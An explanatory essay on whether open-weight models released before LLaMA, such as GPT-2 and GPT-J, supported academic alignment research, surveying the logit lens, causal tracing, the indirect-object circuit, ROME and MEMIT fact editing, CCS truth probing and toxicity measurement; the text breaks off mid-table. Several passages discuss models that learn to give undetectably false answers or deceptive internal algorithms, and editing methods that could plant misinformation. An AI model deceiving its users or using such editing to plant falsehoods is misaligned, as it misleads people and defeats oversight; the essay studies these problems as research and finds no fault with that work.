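# Did GPT-2, GPT-J, OPT and BLOOM already enable academic alignment research before 2023?

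## The models released from 2019 to 2023 and the claim about 2023

An open-weight language model has trained parameters that people outside the organisation that built it can download and run. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, and by the end of 2022 researchers could also get GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT and BLOOM. When Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, academics had already had downloadable models for four years. Alignment research is work on making a model do what its developers or users intend, or on detecting when it does not. According to a common account, universities entered this research only after LLaMA's release, but that account would need to include a reason why the earlier models were inadequate.

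### Weights, activations and two kinds of access

A language model of this family estimates how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of these estimates:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

To generate text, a program picks a likely next token, appends it and runs the model again.

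The weights are the numbers that training sets, and the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them. They stay fixed from one input to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes between an input and its prediction, so they differ for every sentence. A gradient gives, for each weight, how much some chosen quantity (usually the prediction error) would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Training consists mostly of computing gradients and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error.

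A base model has been trained only to predict the next token. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, because web pages often contain lists of questions. Instruction tuning is further training of a base model on examples of requests and good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a reward function is fitted to their preferences, and the model is trained further to produce outputs with a high reward. An assistant model has been trained with one or both of these methods to answer users helpfully and, in some cases, to refuse.

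White-box access lets researchers read and change a model's weights, activations and gradients. API access lets them send prompts to a model on its owner's servers and get text back, sometimes with token probabilities or limited fine-tuning. OpenAI offered GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model it announced in 2020, only through an API. InfoQ (2021) reported that OpenAI did not release the trained model files.

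In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, Shevlane names five ways the GPT-3 API was a poorer research platform than an open model. Because of usage quotas, one student had to work out which experiments she could run on the biggest model. Researchers could not see the weights or activations. They could fine-tune the model on new data but not alter it in other ways, such as by editing neurons they suspected of doing a particular job. OpenAI also withheld the training data and the copies of the model from earlier in training.

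Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the volunteer group EleutherAI, described to Shevlane an experiment that no API customer could have run. The group trained a classifier on the activations at one layer of a GPT model to recognise qualities such as rudeness or funniness. The classifier performed better the deeper the layer was, until the last layer, where performance collapsed.

Researchers could still do a good deal through the API. The GPT-3 studies that Shevlane collects include a test by Lin and colleagues of how truthful the model's answers were, and a paper in which Abid and colleagues found anti-Muslim bias. One of his interviewees said in March 2021 that the practical gap between having API access and having the weights was smaller than it looked, partly because people doing low-level interpretability (working out what the parts of a network compute) did not need the largest models when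 they still had so much to learn about the small ones. If that is right, it counts quite directly against the 2023 account, because GPT-2 was a small model that anyone could download.

### The releases

The table gives the main releases, with M for millions and B for billions of parameters. All of them are base models, LLaMA included.

| Model | Developer | Sizes | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 124M, 355M, 774M, 1.5B | February, May, August and November 2019 |
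| GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | 1.3B, 2.7B | March 2021 |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | 6B | June 2021 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20B | February 2022 |
| OPT | Meta AI | nine sizes, 125M to 175B | May 2022 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176B | 2022 |
| LLaMA | Meta AI | 7B, 13B, 33B, 65B | February 2023 |

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, recall that the early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Some contributors held university posts, and three of that paper's five authors list one. This matters because a paper counts as academic research if it has at least one university author, but not if volunteers alone wrote it. BigScience was much larger, with over 1,200 registered participants. It grew out of work by the company Hugging Face and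 the French language-processing community, and it used a French public supercomputer.

The models called "open" differed in who could get them. Meta released the largest OPT model and all of LLaMA only to researchers who applied, while EleutherAI let anyone download its models.

Parameter counts are also only a rough guide to what a model can do. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported that their 13B model beat the 175B GPT-3 on most benchmarks. They trained it on a trillion tokens, whereas OPT's training corpus held about 180 billion. They also named OPT, GPT-NeoX and BLOOM as exceptions to the general secrecy about training data, but said none was competitive with Google's PaLM-62B or DeepMind's Chinchilla.

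### What the developers said the releases were for

According to OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company at first held back the larger versions of GPT-2 because it worried about misuse and wanted time to analyse the risks on the smaller ones. In August 2019 OpenAI announced partnerships with four research organisations. Cornell University was studying people's susceptibility to machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute was studying how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Texas at Austin was researching statistical detection of the model's output, and the University of Oregon was studying its biases.

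OpenAI said it released the full 1.5B model in November 2019 to help people detect GPT-2's outputs and to give the community a test case of a complete staged release. By then the Cornell group had surveyed readers, who gave the 1.5B model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the 355M model's. The Middlebury group had fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. So university researchers were studying risks from an open-weight model in 2019. But these groups were working by agreement with OpenAI, on an unreleased model as well as a public one, so their projects are weak evidence for what the public download made possible.

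EleutherAI was the first of these developers to rest its case on safety research. In a 2021 blog post EleutherAI argued that some important safety work "can only be done with access to large, pretrained models" and that researchers with few resources should be able to do it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

- Interpretability, which the group thought especially useful to safety, requires the model itself.
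- Some capabilities worth studying show up only in larger models. The post's example is the ability to improve at a task from a few examples in the prompt.
- The first AI powerful enough to transform society might turn out to be a scaled-up version of existing language models, so findings about those could carry over.
- GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so another model of its size would be safe enough to release, and researchers could use the time before more dangerous ones arrived.

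The post also defends release against the worry about misuse. EleutherAI argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed well-funded actors that scaling up was enough. The figure is rhetorical, with no calculation behind it. The group did not think openness was always right, and said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

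Black, Biderman and colleagues, in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, made the alignment case at greater length. They hoped that the release would let alignment researchers who otherwise had no access to large language models use them. Their interest was in "prosaic" alignment, the study of how to align a very powerful AI built mainly with techniques that machine learning already uses. They proposed several lines of work:

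- reverse-engineering the algorithms inside the network, in the hope of catching deceptive ones before they do harm;
- using a language model's knowledge of human values as the reward signal for training other systems;
- getting a model to write out its reasoning, so that people can inspect it;
- testing whether the characters a model simulates are less prone to power-seeking than agents trained by reinforcement learning;
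- using models as tools to assist alignment research itself.

Black and colleagues granted that researchers could do some prosaic alignment work through an API. But researchers need the weights for interpretability, which depends on reading and changing the numbers inside the network, and for much of the work on controlling models or making them robust, which involves training them further. To help research on how models change as they learn, Black and colleagues published the weights saved at every thousandth training step.

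They also wrote, in early 2022, that a number of researchers were already using EleutherAI's previous models for alignment research. This almost directly contradicts the 2023 account, but they cite only three works in support. One is a 2020 piece by a pseudonymous writer, which predates EleutherAI's first GPT-style model, released in March 2021. The citations are enough to show that such research existed, but they give little indication of how much there was or how much came from universities.

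In this paper, Black and colleagues held that many properties of future AI cannot be studied in models that can "barely form coherent sentences", and that researchers need models as close to the cutting edge as they can get. Shevlane's interviewee, however, thought that interpretability researchers had plenty to do on small models. Both can be right about different projects. Someone tracing how a network stores a fact can work on GPT-2, while someone studying whether a model misleads its users needs a model capable of misleading them.

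The stated reasons for releasing OPT and BLOOM were broader. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) complained that only a few well-resourced labs had full access to large models, and that this held back progress on robustness, bias and toxicity. They wanted to enable "reproducible and responsible research at scale" and to bring more people into the study of the models' effects. Le Scao and colleagues likewise wrote that most of the research community was shut out of developing large models, and they presented BLOOM as a step towards democratising the technology. Phang and colleagues saw little to no focus on technical alignment in BigScience, the project that produced BLOOM, though they were comparing it with their own group.

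Nine months after OPT, Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) made nearly the same complaint in nearly the same words: restricted access had limited researchers' ability to understand how and why large language models work. The stated cause had changed from a few labs keeping full access to themselves in 2022 to the resources researchers needed to train and run such models, for which Meta offered smaller models as the remedy. The wording of a launch announcement is limited evidence, but it counts somewhat against the idea that OPT had solved the access problem. EleutherAI's later account of its own history does too. Its website describes its early years as a time of providing large models "when almost none were public", and says that its focus moved from releasing models to studying them as public access improved.

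### The Alpaca team's complaint and three versions of the claim

The best-known statement from academics came in March 2023, when a Stanford University group announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues wrote in *Alpaca* that academic research on instruction-following models "has been difficult" because no easily accessible model came close to closed ones such as OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They expected their release to let academics run controlled scientific studies on such models.

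This is first-hand testimony from people at a well-funded university and deserves weight, but they were also presenting a product that filled the gap they described. Taori and colleagues claimed only that research on instruction-following models was difficult. They did not say that it was impossible, or that research on language models in general was difficult. They also did not deny that academics could use text-davinci-003 through its API, as they had just done to generate Alpaca's training data.

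People who call 2023 a turning point may therefore mean quite different things:

1. **Impossibility.** Before 2023 academics could not do alignment research on language models.
2. **No assistants.** They could do it on base models, but not on assistant models.
3. **Rarity.** They could do it, and few did.

The impossibility claim is the easiest to refute, because it takes only one sound alignment study done by university researchers before 2023. If that study used GPT-2 or GPT-J rather than GPT-3 through an API, it also shows that the earlier open models were of some use.

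The claim about assistants is closest to what Taori and colleagues wrote, and it is plausible on its face because every release in the table was a base model. But a university group could in principle do the instruction tuning or RLHF itself on GPT-2 or GPT-J, as the Stanford group did with LLaMA. The claim therefore depends on whether anyone had done so, and whether the result behaved enough like a commercial assistant to be worth studying.

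Examples do not settle the rarity claim. Testing it requires counts of papers before and after February 2023, and a reason to credit LLaMA with the growth. Crediting LLaMA is hard because much else was happening at the time. Taori and colleagues open with ChatGPT, Claude and Bing Chat, and note that many people by then used such models regularly, even for work. These products would have drawn academics towards the subject whether or not Meta had released anything. The rarity claim is also compatible with the claim about assistants, since there may have been few academic studies of any kind and hardly any on assistant models.

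### Narrow and wide senses of alignment

The answer also depends on what counts as alignment research. Safety research in the wide sense includes toxicity, bias, privacy and misuse as well as alignment. A university study that gave GPT-2 the openings of ordinary sentences and measured how often it continued them abusively would clearly count, as does the University of Oregon's 2019 project to probe GPT-2 for bias. By this standard, academics were at work within months of the first release, and the claim that such research was impossible before 2023 was never true.

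It is less clear whether the toxicity study counts as alignment research in the narrow sense. Black and colleagues define alignment as the problem of getting increasingly powerful and autonomous systems to "perform the users' wishes faithfully and without unintended consequences". GPT-2 was trained to predict text, not to carry out anyone's wishes, and some text on the web is abusive, so an abusive continuation can be an accurate prediction. On that reading, the study measures a property of the training data and has little to do with alignment. However, the definition could also cover abuse in response to an innocent prompt, as an unintended consequence. The case is stronger if the researchers go on to change GPT-2 so that it stops producing abuse. They are then trying to make a model behave as they intend, which is alignment work even in the narrow sense, though the model is weak and the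 goal modest.

Taori and colleagues used the wide sense. They wanted academics to work on false information, social stereotypes and toxic language, and university researchers could study all three in GPT-2 or GPT-J. But those researchers could not easily get a model that had these faults and also followed instructions about as well as text-davinci-003.

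## Reading and editing the internals of GPT-2 and GPT-J

Researchers can study a network's internals as long as the model can do the task in question, even if it can't follow instructions. Such studies are therefore the best evidence against the claim that academic alignment research was impossible before 2023, although some of the researchers worked outside universities.

### The residual stream and the logit lens

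The earlier open models are all transformers, networks that consist of a stack of similar layers. The model keeps a vector (a list of numbers, 1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2) for each token in the text, and every layer adds something to it:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the vector for one token after layer l. The attention part of the layer contributes aₗ, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each token's vector separately, contributes mₗ. Because the layers only add to the vector, researchers treat it as a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to, and call it the residual stream.

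After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix, W_U. This gives a score, called a logit, for each of the 50,257 entries in GPT-2's vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, tried applying the same final step to vectors from the middle of the network. The post, *interpreting GPT*, named the method the logit lens:

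pₗ = softmax(W_U · norm(hₗ))

The norm function rescales the vector, as the model does before its final step. The result pₗ is the next-token prediction the model would give if it stopped after layer l. The method uses only the intermediate activations and a matrix that comes with the weights, so it requires no training.

The lens produced readable guesses when applied to the 48-layer GPT-2 as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "an aut", an intermediate layer's top guess was "oreceptor", and later layers gave the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the text continues with "billion", but the intermediate guess was "million" and the final prediction was a comma. In general, the earliest layers gave nonsense or words of the right part of speech, and the prediction was often close to its final form long before the last layer. Copying was an exception. In a passage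 that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top guess only in the last few layers.

nostalgebraist warned that the activations probably hold other information that this method cannot show. A more practical problem came up when people moved to other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper also warns of drift: a network may represent the same feature differently from one layer to the next, in which case the final layer's matrix is the wrong key for the earlier ones. Anyone who had only GPT-2 to work with could easily have taken the lens for a general fact about transformers.

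The post is good evidence that GPT-2 was an adequate model to study, but it isn't evidence about universities, because a pseudonymous blog post doesn't count as academic research.

### Activation patching

The logit lens shows what an intermediate vector would predict, but not whether that vector affected the model's answer. Activation patching tests this by copying an activation from one run of the model into another and checking whether the output changes. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a version called causal tracing to look for where GPT-2 XL (1.5B parameters) recalls facts. All four authors worked at universities (MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion in Israel).

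Causal tracing takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers store every activation. The correct continuation is "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses track of what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean activation, at one token and one layer.

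If o is the correct answer and h the restored activation, then

total effect = P(o | clean) − P(o | corrupted)

indirect effect of h = P(o | corrupted, h restored) − P(o | corrupted)

An activation with a large indirect effect carries much of the information the model uses to produce the fact. Meng and colleagues found that, averaged over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of them. That vector belonged to the last token of the subject's name, which in the example above is the final piece of "Needle". Most of the effect at this position came from the MLPs, whose contributions peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

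They had expected strong effects in the last layers, just before the prediction, because the answer has to be present there, but the early site was a new finding. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve what the model has memorised about a subject as soon as its name is complete, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

### One sentence through the circuit in GPT-2 small

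*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used patching to explain a whole behaviour of GPT-2 small, the 124M-parameter model. All five authors worked at Redwood Research, a non-profit, and one, Jacob Steinhardt, was also at UC Berkeley. The paper counts as academic by the usual test of one university author, but it is a weak example of what universities were doing by themselves.

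The behaviour is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured this by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Their explanation runs through attention heads. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads working in parallel. A head gives a weight to every earlier token and copies information mainly from the tokens with the largest weights, which is what it means for a head to attend to a token. In the example sentence, the main steps are these:

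1. At "went", previous-token heads write down that the token before was "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to "went", using the note left there. Both kinds write into the residual stream that this name has occurred before, and where.
3. At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pick up that signal. (S stands for the subject, John.) They pass it to the name-mover heads in later layers, whose attention to both Johns drops.
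4. The name-mover heads, also at "to", now attend mostly to "Mary". They copy the name into the residual stream, which raises its logit.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They took a head's activation from a matching sentence with three unrelated names, patched it into the original run along one path at a time, and measured how much the logit difference fell. They then checked whether each group of heads did what its label implied. When they simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

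The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Two of the heads, called negative name movers, reduce the model's preference for the correct answer, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. When the researchers disabled all the name movers, backup name movers compensated, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They guessed that this redundancy came from training with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network.

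The circuit passed some tests and failed others. With every head outside it switched off, it still reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. This is limited evidence for the circuit, because a simpler one without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model. A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, which should get worse by similar amounts if the circuit contains everything the model uses. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the original logit difference. So the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit doesn't include.

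The explanation did suggest an attack. The model identifies the wrong name by its repetition, so Wang and colleagues repeated the right name too, by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day." The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They admitted that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

This work's relevance to alignment rests on Black and colleagues' hope that researchers will one day use such reverse-engineering to catch deceptive algorithms. The work doesn't make GPT-2 safer, and picking the right name isn't really an alignment problem.

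### Editing a fact with ROME

If facts sit in the middle MLPs, changing an MLP's weights should change a fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. They treated the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a lookup table. A vector k standing for a subject goes in as the key, and a vector v standing for what the model knows about that subject comes out as the value, so that Wk ≈ v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME does three things:

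1. It finds the key. It runs the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the activations inside the MLP at the last token. Call this k\*.
2. It finds the value. By gradient descent it searches for an MLP output v\* that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty if the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" change.
3. It changes the matrix so that k\* now retrieves v\*:

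Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The edited matrix Ŵ maps k\* to exactly v\*, because the added term multiplied by k\* equals v\* − Wk\*. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises which keys normally reach this layer and keeps the change small for other subjects. The added matrix is rank one, meaning it is a single column times a single row.

The ROME paper introduced CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements, to test whether an edited model had learned a fact or only a phrase. Each statement comes with rewordings that should also produce the new answer, and with questions about similar subjects whose answers should not change. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to place Pierre Curie in medicine, the model also described him as the inventor of the first vaccine under a different prompt. It still placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy,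 as it had before the edit, whereas two other editing methods moved him into medicine as well. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J on the new statements taught it the new answer every time, but it then gave the wrong answer for about nine in ten of the similar subjects.

ROME can edit only one fact at a time, and only in one direction, so "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Fifteen volunteers judged text from models edited with ROME to be more consistent with the new fact, but somewhat less fluent, than text from models edited with a constrained kind of fine-tuning. The edited models also add plausible but false details.

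ROME is a strong candidate for the single study that would refute the claim that academic alignment research was impossible before 2023. Every author was at a university, the models were GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and the paper appeared a year before LLaMA. Three of the four authors had an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. A sceptic can fairly reply that the grant shows only what the funder hoped for, and that editing a model to say the Space Needle is in Paris does not make it obey anyone. The paper presents ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge. It counts as alignment research if one accepts that alignment includes understanding and controlling a network's internals, as most people in the field did by then.

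### Ten thousand edits at once

In October 2022 most of the same group published a successor called MEMIT. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, were again all at MIT, Northeastern or the Technion, and again had an alignment grant from Open Philanthropy. ROME forces one key to return one exact value. MEMIT looks for the change Δ that fits many new pairs as closely as possible while disturbing the old ones as little as possible:

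Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, R is the difference between the wanted values and those the old weights return, and C₀ has the same role as C in ROME. MEMIT also spreads the change across several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8.

The table gives results on CounterFact in per cent. The first column of figures shows how often the edited model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the true one. The last column shows how often it still assigns a higher probability to the true answer for similar subjects, with the unedited model's score in brackets.

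| Model and method | Edits | New answer | New answer, reworded | Similar subjects intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | one at a time | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 (78.1) |
| GPT-J, ROME | one at a time | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 (83.0) |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 10,000 together | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 (83.5) |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, MEMIT | 10,000 together | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 (81.6) |

When Meng and colleagues applied ROME repeatedly to GPT-J, performance began to degrade at 32 edits and was about 50% on all three measures after 10,000. MEMIT performed far better, though it damaged some neighbouring facts. Its 10,000 edits took about seven and a half hours. GPT-J fitted on a single 48-gigabyte workstation graphics card and GPT-NeoX-20B needed two, so a university group could work on a 20-billion-parameter model without a supercomputer.

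*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports less favorable results for MEMIT when it makes edits one after another instead of in a batch. On GPT-J, the damage to other stored facts grew steadily with the number of edits, and GPT-2 XL also lost performance gradually. ROME inserted each fact more reliably than MEMIT until the model broke down.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. Meng and his co-authors had warned that people could use editing to plant misinformation, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses ROME's mathematics to detect edits. Every row of the matrix that ROME adds is a multiple of the same vector, and the paper shows how this can help identify the edited layer.

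### Where a fact sits and where an edit works

In January 2023, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing a fact by editing a middle MLP does not establish that the fact was stored there. ROME's success had seemed to confirm causal tracing, because tracing pointed to the middle MLPs and editing one of them changed the fact. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal were at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and Hase did the work while a student researcher at Google, where the other two authors were based.

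They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knows, each one separately. Many of the facts appeared to be outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, such as in layers 16 to 20. The correlation between how strongly tracing linked a fact to layer 6 and how well editing that layer worked was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. If location mattered, it should have been positive. In a regression, the choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

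Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to resemble tracing more closely. They tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the right answer to a noised prompt. The last task matches tracing almost exactly, but even then tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

Meng and his co-authors had reported a good match between tracing and editing, but they compared averages over many facts, and the match disappears when facts are examined individually. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what the model has gathered in others, so that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to. The ROME paper had itself conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could hold a given fact. ROME therefore remains a way to change a model's output, but a successful edit can no longer be taken as proof of where a fact was stored, an inference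 that many interpretability papers had relied on.

This exchange, which took place before LLaMA came out, may matter more to the history of the field than either paper. One group made a claim about GPT-J, and a second group overturned part of it by repeating the measurement in finer detail with the same weights and dataset. The second group could not have done this with only API access to a closed model.

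### Looking for truth in the activations

ROME changes what a model outputs, while contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for what a model represents as true, whatever it outputs. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, December 2022) presented CCS. Of its four authors, three were at UC Berkeley and one was at Peking University.

This study had the most direct alignment motive of those covered here. A model that imitates people will repeat their mistakes, and a model rewarded for answers that people find convincing may learn to give false answers that people cannot detect. Burns and colleagues wanted a method that would still work in these cases, so it could not rely on the model's answers or on human labels of what is true.

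They rely on consistency. The method turns each yes–no question into two statements: "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The model reads both, and the researchers record its activations. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each of them, and do the same for the "No" statements, so that the final word itself does not give the pair away. Then they train a probe, a very small classifier that turns an activation into a probability p that the statement is true. The training minimises the sum of two terms:

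L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The loss has two terms, and neither depends on the right answer. The first is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalises it. The loss is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, but only 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1.

Burns and colleagues tried this on six downloadable models and ten datasets. They compared it with zero-shot answering, which gives the model the question and takes the answer it rates more likely, after correcting for any general bias towards one answer. The last column shows a probe trained with the correct labels, as a rough upper limit. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give about 50.

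| Model | Zero-shot | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

CCS beat zero-shot answers by four points on average, excluding T0, which its developers had trained on nine of the ten datasets. GPT-J gained 5.7 points, but its zero-shot accuracy was very low, and it still had the worst CCS score of the six models. The labelled probe reached 78.1% on GPT-J, so the model's internals contained the information and CCS failed to recover most of it.

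The most striking result came from UnifiedQA, a version of T5 further trained on question answering. When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. A lie detector should stay accurate when the model's own answers get worse, but the evidence that CCS does so is thin. The wrong answers did not mislead most of the models. Burns and colleagues also noted that a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect, so the drop may only reflect an unusual prompt. They did not test any model that was actively deceiving anyone.

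This complicates the case for GPT-J. The study is pre-LLaMA academic alignment research on open weights, but GPT-J gave the weakest results in it. The better results came from T5, DeBERTa and UnifiedQA, downloadable models from other families. Accounts that start with LLaMA tend to overlook those models too.

A year later Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), all at Google DeepMind or Google Research, argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that CCS does not find knowledge at all. Their first proof starts with any yes–no property h of a question, such as whether it contains the letter q. If the probe outputs h for x⁺ and 1 − h for x⁻, the two outputs always add up to one and one of them is always zero. Both loss terms are then zero, so the probe scores as well as a perfect probe for truth.

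The proof shows that such probes exist but, as Farquhar and colleagues noted, not that training finds them. They tested this with experiments, mainly on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews that the probes were supposed to sort into positive and negative. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, and many of the CCS probes perfectly separated the reviews ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In a more natural version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to detect her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

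They did not test GPT-J, but they tested T5, one of the original six models, and report similar results across models. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the subtraction step as the weak point. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, the final word. CCS then relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge, but it may be something else.

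The objection is sound, and CCS in its original form is not a lie detector. But that hardly affects the historical question, because other researchers kept working on the problem the paper raised. In 2023, some of them used LLaMA-class models for inference-time intervention, a technique that shifts activations towards truthful answers while the model generates text.

### GPT-2 in 2026

Researchers still use GPT-2, although far stronger open-weight models are available. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John sentences. Its stated reasons are that the model gets some prompts right and others wrong (79.7% right in this study), the answer is one token and easy to score, and the names, places and sentence patterns vary in a controlled way. New findings can also be compared with the existing literature on the circuit. A newer and better model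 would lack that advantage, and might get too few prompts wrong for a study of failure.

That literature makes it harder to use known circuits to test the AI agents that researchers now build to do interpretability experiments. An agent that can recite a circuit from its training data does not have to discover it, so a good score may be very weak evidence that it can make such discoveries. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 describes the GPT-2 small circuit, including its name movers and S-inhibition heads. The answer refers to published head numbers and tutorials, and wrongly credits Anthropic with Redwood Research's discovery of the circuit.

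*CounterMoral* (2026) is closer to alignment in its purpose, since it tests whether editing methods can change a model's moral judgements. The main experiments use GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. A smaller experiment uses Llama-2-7B with ROME as the only method, which the paper attributes to limited resources, so hardware limits evidently still lead some researchers to use the older model.

Researchers dispute how much such results reveal about larger models, and those who produced them have been cautious. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-2 small to the model organisms of biology, species that scientists study closely because some of what they learn holds for others. But when they took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up and three times as large, some of the heads that directly affected the answer did not attend to the two names at all, which suggested a more complicated mechanism.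 Hase and colleagues warned that their conclusions might not hold for models larger than GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Editing tools have transferred to larger models better than detailed circuit maps have. MEMIT, for example, worked on GPT-NeoX-20B nearly as well as on GPT-J.

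## Measuring falsehood, toxicity and memorised text in the earlier models

Interpretability research requires a model's weights, but researchers can often study its outputs through an API. Studies of GPT-2's and GPT-J's outputs are therefore weaker evidence that open weights mattered, even when they are clearly safety research. In some of these papers, the researchers also tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's API.

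### Toxic continuations of innocent prompts

For *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, all at the University of Washington, took 100,000 sentences from the web and cut each one in half. They gave each first half to a model 25 times and had it generate up to 20 tokens each time. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, scored each continuation from 0 to 1, and they counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic.

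When the prompt itself was not toxic, GPT-2 small wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 48% of prompts, and GPT-3 did so for 50%. The share of all continuations that were toxic could be much lower. If every prompt carried the same risk q on each attempt, then 1 − (1 − q)²⁵ = 0.48 gives q ≈ 0.026 for GPT-2 small, or about one continuation in 40. The detector overrates the toxicity of text that mentions minorities, and its scores correlated only moderately (0.65) with the researchers' own judgements of 100 GPT-2 outputs.

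This part of the study did not need open weights, since the group ran the same test on GPT-3 through the API. But they also tried to make GPT-2 less toxic, which required more than its outputs. The table shows the share of non-toxic prompts after which each version of GPT-2 wrote something toxic at least once.

| Method | What it changes | Toxic at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 48% |
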